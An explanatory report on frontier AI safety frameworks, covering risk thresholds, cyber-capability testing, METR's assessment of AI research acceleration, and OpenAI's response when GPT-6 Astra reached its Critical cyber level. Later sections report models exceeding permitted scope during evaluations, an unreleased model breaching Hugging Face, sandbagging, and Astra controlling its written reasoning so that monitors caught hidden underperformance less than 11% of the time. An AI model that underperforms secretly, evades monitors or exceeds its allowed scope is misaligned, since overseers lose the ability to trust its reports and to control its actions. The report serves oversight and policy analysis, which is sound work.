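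Some revisions also made thresholds vaguer or removed them. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of the acceleration in AI research that would cross its threshold. The September 2025 version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out.

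These scores measure documents, so a company gets no credit for good work it keeps private, and a badly placed threshold can score well if the company describes it clearly. SaferAI had helped G42, the Emirati company that came third, write its framework. The assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Marginal risk

Under many frameworks, developers judge a model by how much it adds to existing dangers. This is often sensible. Criminals attacked computers long before language models existed, and a developer shouldn't be held responsible for all cybercrime. The added risk is also easier to estimate than the total. Koessler and colleagues recommend using added risk for hazards that AI makes worse, provided that developers state it in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from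 shark attacks.

The marginal risk then depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI (for example, the technology of 2023) with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a rival has already released a model that gives attackers a 0.3% chance of success.

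| Situation | Chance per attempt | Expected successes a year | Added since the last release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.1% | 0.02 | – | – |
| Rival's model | 0.3% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Next model, equally capable | 0.3% | 0.06 | 0 | 0.04 |

The next model adds no risk beyond the rival's, so by that measure its developer could release it without safeguards. But the total stays at 0.06 expected successes, well above the accepted 0.04. The rival can now make the same excuse, since withdrawing either model alone would not lower the total. Small increases can also push the total past the accepted level. If every developer allows itself to add 0.01 expected successes with each release, four releases raise the total from 0.02 to 0.06 without anyone exceeding the allowance.

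*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The companies reasonably argue that if an equally dangerous model is available with weaker safeguards, anyone seeking dangerous help will use it, and strict safeguards elsewhere will inconvenience honest users without protecting anybody. OpenAI's framework permits weaker safeguards only if they would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and the company promises to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others carry on with fewer safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI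 Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues similarly that a model whose weights anyone can download adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. It concedes, however, that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

That concession matters because the argument works only if a developer knows that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic was unsure whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold when it released the model. The argument also assumes that a second model leads to no new attempts. If the second model reached new users and attempts rose from 20 to 30 a year, expected successes would rise to 0.09 a year, even though each attempt had the same chance of success. Attackers might also combine two models with different strengths.

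Transport regulators in Europe also use a comparison, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Comparing a model with a careless rival's instead makes the worst product the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

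Marginal risk is least useful for loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that these scenarios have no baseline in a world without AI. A rival's recklessness also does little to justify a company's own risk-taking. If two companies each run a system with an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%, and the second company adds about half of that.

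A regime could keep what is useful in marginal risk by deciding whether a model crosses the threshold separately from whether a safeguard is worth requiring. It could measure the threshold from a fixed date before modern AI, so that a careless release couldn't move it. Developers and regulators would consider rivals' models only afterwards, when deciding whether a particular safeguard would still protect anyone. If it wouldn't, and the total risk was over the limit, no single developer could fix the problem. A regulator would have to act against the rival's model or pay for better defences.

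### Vague thresholds for cyberattacks

Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in companies' frameworks and found few that anyone could check. Many are defined by "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what a person could manage without it. Amazon's threshold requires "material uplift", Microsoft's "meaningful uplift" and Google DeepMind's "sufficient uplift", but it is unclear how much uplift each term means. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. A few companies have come closer to this. Magic, a small AI developer, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in what it costs a malicious expert to discover new zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) or to break critical infrastructure. OpenAI proposed a doubling of an operator's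 productivity in its first framework but dropped the figure in a later version.

Many thresholds also don't specify the baseline, or whether the user is a novice or an expert. They are yes-or-no cut-offs that treat a model just below the line as safe. Jackson and colleagues also think companies focus too much on spectacular attacks, such as a model breaking into a fully patched corporate network by itself, and too little on gradual improvements to ordinary attacks. This last criticism now looks weaker. In January 2026 they called such break-ins low-probability events, but by December two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened simulated network unaided, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

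Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. For phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), the variables might include how convincing the messages are, how many attackers send them and how well filters work. The probabilities come from test results, incident data and expert opinion, and new evidence about one variable updates the probabilities for the others.

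A two-variable example shows how this works. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated AI phishing got 54% of its targets to click, about as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for traditional attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of phishing messages are of expert quality without a certain model and 70% with it. The chance that a target clicks is

without the model: 0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 12% ≈ 20%

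with the model: 0.7 × 54% + 0.3 × 12% ≈ 41%

A new filter that stopped half of all messages would cut the second figure to about 21%. The same model could be over a risk threshold one year and under it the next because defences had improved.

The method has serious limits. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and companies may exaggerate threats in industry reports to sell protection. Someone also has to keep the network up to date. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach without proposing a definitive threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) goes further by modeling scenarios such as data theft and ransomware attacks on small companies. It estimates the risk from each with no significant use of AI and with every attacker using AI fully. This seems workable for cyberattacks, which have a long record of incidents. Loss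 of control has no comparable record, so its probabilities would rest almost entirely on expert opinion.

### Hazards that nobody listed

All these methods begin with a harm that someone has named. Cyberattacks are a well-known harm, but Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations from its policy in February 2026. The previous version had described models that could "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, though it gave them no risk level. In April, when no threshold in the company's main policy covered cyberattacks, its Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network at the UK AI Security Institute.

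Anthropic still tested for this danger, and in December 2025 it had sorted cyberattacks into risk tiers in a separate compliance document. But outsiders could no longer learn from its main policy which test result would require which safeguard. OpenAI's framework did have cyber thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The Institute said its December results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models it had tested.

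The next case is harder to fit to any threshold. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, the companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They told the US government before publishing and are withholding their methods.

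None of the company thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected in January 2026 mentions cryptography. Most concern finding flaws in software or carrying out attacks. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, covers working exploits for hardened systems and new attack strategies that a model both devises and executes. A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic algorithm is neither an exploit nor an attack strategy, although an attacker might use it to develop both. Google DeepMind's wording refers to additional expected harm from high-impact attacks, so it might cover the discovery of such a weakness, but only once someone had estimated that harm. Safeguards on the model would also have given only partial protection, because once a model has found the weakness, anyone who learns the method can use it without the model, however well the company protects the weights.

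Any list of dangerous capabilities will have gaps, so a regime needs a way to find what is missing. SaferAI scored nine of the twelve companies at 0% on commitments to look for unknown risks, and the other three at no more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk, but its successor did not. Meta's framework allows for new kinds of risk, but the process starts only when a model can enable a threat scenario from beginning to end, which may be too late.

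A risk threshold can help here because a limit on expected deaths or damage applies to every route to the harm, including routes nobody had thought of. A law could require developers to report any finding that might push expected harm over the limit, even if it matched no listed capability, and to keep the details secret until someone had estimated the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI warned the government about the cryptographic weaknesses, but none of the thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected would have required them to.

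## Testing whether a model has crossed the line

A capability threshold has no effect until somebody turns its wording into a test and decides which result counts as crossing it. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, tests how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, and its exercises show what such a test involves.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

Testers first need tasks that resemble the danger. They can't let a model attack real companies, so the Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Because the testers count completed steps, they can see progress long before any model finishes. The range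 has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so attacking it is easier than attacking a well-guarded company.

Testers also choose the model's tools and computing budget. On The Last Ones, each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and the Institute averaged its results over ten runs. Performance was still rising at that limit, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, so a larger budget would probably have produced higher scores.

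Elicitation can take more work than the rest of the testing. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, so testers often ask for a version without those safeguards. They also improve the instructions, repair tools that the model can't use properly, and may train it further on tasks like those in the test. If they do this badly, the model looks safer than it is. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the Institute says its tests may underestimate models that nobody has tuned for them. This error matters most for models with downloadable weights, since anyone can keep tuning them after release.

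Testers also need something to compare a score with. If a threshold concerns help for novices, they can give one group the model and another only ordinary internet access, then compare the groups' results. Such trials are slow and expensive, so the groups tend to be small and a modest difference may be due to chance. Cyber tests usually compare the model with a human expert or another model, and small differences mean little there too. On the Institute's hardest isolated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that The Decoder says is within the margin of error.

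Before seeing the results, the developer should choose the score at which it will treat the model as over the line and decide how to handle an ambiguous result. If it waits for proof of danger, an ambiguous result will change nothing. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, announcing on the basis of preliminary tests that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The cautious approach is better when a test can easily miss an ability.

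Finally, the score that triggers safeguards should be lower than the danger level, to leave a margin for any gains from better tools or further training before the next test. That margin may need to be large. An early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training) completed it in 6 of 10. A line set at success in half of all attempts would have fallen between the two results. Nobody can calculate such gains in advance, so regular retesting is also necessary.

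### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret because the budget may have been too small, the tools may have been broken, or the model may have been holding back. Even after testers address these problems, the model may fail through bad luck, and the possible effect of luck is easy to calculate.

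Suppose the model's true chance of success in one run is p. The chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest true rate that is still compatible with no successes at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, the upper bound at 95% confidence (p = 1 − 0.05^(0.1) ≈ 0.26).

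| Runs, all failures | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Successes in 1,000 real attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. An attacker who can try 100 times with a 3% success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that the runs are independent. If the same faulty tool spoils all of them, 100 runs provide hardly more information than one. The result also applies only to the tasks and conditions in the test, so a real attacker with more computing power or better software may do better than the table shows. More runs reduce only the uncertainty due to luck. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that avoids wasting runs by stopping tests where results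 are precise enough and continuing where they are uncertain.

Luck also complicates comparisons between versions. Mythos Preview's two versions together had nine successes on The Last Ones. If they were equally capable, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine about 18% of the time. The newer version's result on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, is easier to interpret. No model had completed it before, and the AI Security Institute reported that the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Earlier failures did not show the limit of what AI models could do, or even of what Mythos Preview could do after more training.

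### Zero Energy and sudden jumps

The Institute later built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The Institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that defenders recommend.

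The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and Constantin adds the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% (0.05^(1/12)) under the same conditions. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

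Those conditions favoured the models. The Institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. But switching off the safeguards was the right choice for a threshold test, because a developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding how strongly to protect it. The missing defenders and the setup error are more serious limitations. Repeating the test without the error would show how much it mattered.

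The difference between model generations is hard to dismiss, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successor succeeded in every run that finished. Henry de Zoete, the Institute's chief executive, wrote that the Institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". A model first completed The Last Ones only in April.

Tests of shorter tasks had given only a partial warning. In September 2026 the security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two generations. On individual challenges in network attack simulation, the average success rate rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities it rose from 85% to 100%, and on evasion it barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The Institute's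 result doesn't contradict this, since the targets differed and Zero Energy may have been less secure than Irregular's hardest ones. But it shows that treating the September failures as proof that hardened networks were safe would have been unwise.

On long tasks, a small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can cause a sudden jump in its success rate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and the model has a chance q of completing each one. If it can't retry a step, its chance of completing the whole attack is q³², which is about 3% when q is 90% and about 72% when q is 99%. Real models can often retry, so the formula exaggerates the effect, but a modest gain in reliability can still take a model from almost never finishing to usually finishing.

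Developers therefore can't rely on the previous model's failures when deciding how to handle the next one. They need to repeat the full test for each generation and track progress on the separate steps, where improvement may appear earlier. The margin for later gains also has to allow for a jump of this size.

Testing powerful models can itself be risky. OpenAI disclosed that models went beyond the permitted scope in 19 identified cases during a routine cyber evaluation that began at the Institute on July 25, 2026, even though their instructions specified which systems were off limits. Two cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another lab. On the scale of loss of control described earlier, these were at least deviations. In October, the Institute described changes to the security of its evaluations and said there was more to do.

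### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Some dangerous abilities can't be reproduced in a test range. A threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, for example, depends on progress across a whole company, to which better models, more computing power and more staff all contribute. If research sped up enough, developers might have very little time to test or control each new model.

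METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

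METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

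Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the acceleration may also be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this last finding, so outsiders can't judge it.

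Small differences in these estimates can change the verdict. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

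METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and interpreted Anthropic's policy and METR's findings to mean that the company had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

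The definition of the threshold matters as much as the data. Suppose overall progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then raise the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old one. Overall progress could therefore be close to a threshold while AI's contribution was further below it. With estimates this uncertain, the policy also needs to specify what happens when the interval includes the threshold, because otherwise the company can choose whichever reading is convenient.

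Surveying staff doesn't solve the problem. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report, which had used a survey of how people worked with the model, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that people estimate such effects badly.

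### Models that recognise a test

All these tests become less informative if the model knows it is being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites research showing that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. It argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve the problem.

A model may deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model could complete a task 80% of the time but held back whenever it recognised a test, which happened in 95% of runs. It would succeed in only 4% of test runs. There would be about a 66% chance of no successes in ten runs, and in that case the usual calculation would put the model's true success rate at no more than 26%. More runs would help only because the model sometimes fails to recognise the test. Sandbagging can't explain a success, though,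 so test recognition gives no reason to doubt the Zero Energy results.

A model may behave well in a test because it suspects that someone is watching. This most directly affects evidence about loss of control, since testers want to know what a model would do if it thought it could get away with something. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR raised the concern that the model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken the assessment of its alignment.

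Researchers have begun to treat a model's ability to recognise tests as part of the danger they measure. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. The evasion score included situational awareness and deliberate underperformance. They multiplied the three scores, on the theory that loss of control requires all three. They then placed the models in 20 simulated scenarios with 20 cases each, and counted a failure when a model completed a harmful objective without the monitor detecting it.

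The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, which is encouraging because the component tests need far fewer resources than long simulations. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Models with similar capabilities also had quite different failure rates. GPT-5.2 did comparatively well and Gemini 3 Pro did worse, partly because they differed in evading the monitor, and a capability score alone would not have shown this. The scenarios were also simulations, so a model that detected this could have looked safe in both halves of the study.

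A developer should therefore give little weight to a reassuring result from a model that often recognises tests. The result is still some evidence that the model is safe, but it is a weak reason to remove a safeguard.

### Who tests, who pays and who may publish

Developers run most tests of their own models. They usually have the best access to the models, but also the most to lose from a bad result. Government testers such as the AI Security Institute don't depend on fees from developers, but they still need their cooperation. The Institute could test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards before release only because OpenAI provided it.

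METR falls between the two. It relies on donations and doesn't charge for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free tokens. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team what it called employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. These rules reduce the obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator that wants to return still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

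Access also doesn't guarantee publication. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a newer arrangement put six METR employees in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, but Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

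Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the November assessment. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, which that evidence supported. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, since details of how to accelerate AI research could worsen the danger METR was assessing. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

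METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Any evaluator should have at least this right, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a report lacks evidence or has had it redacted. A regulator with the power to read the full version could check whether the evidence that is too sensitive to publish supports the conclusions.

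## Deciding what a crossed threshold requires

Once a company concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, it has to decide what to do. OpenAI faced this decision with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the top level of its safety framework. It published much of its reasoning as it went, so outsiders can follow the case almost week by week.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" in an area if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It is "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The cybersecurity levels are roughly as follows.

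| Level | What the model can do | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Strong security for the model, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | Safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

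Critical safeguards have to start during development because a model that can break into hardened systems by itself is dangerous wherever it runs. Developers constantly run unfinished models, often with tools for writing and executing code. A thief could steal one, or the model could attack a system on its own initiative. The framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets. An attack there is especially worrying because a model that got past the company's monitoring could also hide every other danger it posed.

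The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard, so OpenAI can end it by writing one. The framework's appendix gives many examples of safeguards for High models but sets out no separate standard for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical threshold.

### From the first warning to the release

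| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a continuing hold on its largest planned run |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
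| September 3 | Released Astra, first to selected organisations |

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it reached its first conclusion the night before the announcement. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading lab to slow down because of its own model's abilities.

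The threshold was only one cause of the slowdown. In the preceding weeks, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slower pace to both events, and OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. The threshold's effect is easier to see in the rules for Astra. OpenAI already required monitoring for training and tests in which its strongest models used tools. On August 7 it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to all Astra work.

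Astra came out 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's posts give no original release date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

OpenAI made the formal finding in *Path to Astra* (2026). Some of the strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser and run its own commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

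This was alarming, but it didn't settle the question by itself, because the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems without saying how many. Irregular had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that it didn't apply. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which the AI Security Institute's results in December supported.

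The timing is less reassuring, because OpenAI declared Astra Critical only two days before releasing it and four days after restarting its largest training run. It had continued some smaller-scale Astra training throughout August under stricter controls. Whether this was consistent with the promised halt depends on when Astra "reached" the level and whether the August security rules counted as a Critical standard, both of which OpenAI decided. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a suspicion, and other frameworks should make "cannot rule out" the trigger for every duty, including a halt. Otherwise a company can delay the formal finding until it is ready to release.

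### The safeguards and what they cost

OpenAI had to guard against people who might use Astra for attacks and against unauthorised attacks by Astra itself. Astra's own attacks could happen inside OpenAI, so OpenAI isolated Astra's workloads from the internet and from the company's other networks. It designed the barriers so that breaking one would not be enough to get out. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and required Astra models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them.

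Inside the company, automated detectors check Astra's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators that read the model's reasoning and actions. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

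OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the models it watches. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If monitored work made up a quarter of OpenAI's computing, the overhead would equal 5% of the total. That would still be very expensive for a company short of computing power. OpenAI later extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools.

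The first protection against misuse is the model's own refusals. OpenAI tested these with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are still not enough by themselves. If an attacker had ten such prompts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that can block an answer while the model is writing it, and restricts or bans suspicious accounts.

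The last layer is restricted access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying subscribers to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could initially use the most advanced cyber functions, though OpenAI planned to extend more of them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit proving that a flaw was real when users had ordinary access, and 92% when they had Daybreak Blue access. The same model can therefore be far more dangerous in one customer's hands than in another's, so this protection depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets its customers.

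These safeguards also hinder honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the restrictions would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems. OpenAI warned that false alarms could interrupt even tasks unrelated to security.

The monitoring of customers' use also has gaps. It runs while the model works, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor reacts. For some requests that software sends to OpenAI, the system can raise an alert but can't automatically stop the conversation.

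### How OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff describe the remaining risk in an internal report, and a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, although the board can reverse the decision.

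The internal report for Astra drew on extensive testing. One part of the automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours and found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

These results are good evidence that the safeguards make misuse harder, but they can't show that the safeguards are sufficient, because OpenAI never published how much risk it would accept. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". In the Astra case, an 8.5% failure rate for refusals might be fine or terrible depending on how well the other layers work, and the framework sets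 no limit on the combined failure rate.

The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure, including of facts against its own interest, but objects that OpenAI both set the "Critical" threshold and assessed whether it had been crossed. The AI Security Institute's later results partly address this objection for the rating, but not for the safeguards, which the Institute had switched off for that test.

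### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the most worrying of these disclosures because OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a safeguard.

Monitors read a model's written reasoning because it can reveal intentions that the model's actions alone would not. This works less well if the model writes little or can control what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI tested this control by giving models odd instructions, such as alternating capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. When OpenAI asked Astra to think about something else while answering a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

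In tests closer to the real danger, OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This also weakens the evidence that Astra is below the thresholds in other areas, since those findings depend on the model trying its best.

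Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better at catching sabotage. In one set of tests, a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of it, although Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alarm in the system OpenAI actually uses. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In nearly all these tests, OpenAI had told the model to misbehave, so the results show what it can do but are little evidence of how it tends to behave.

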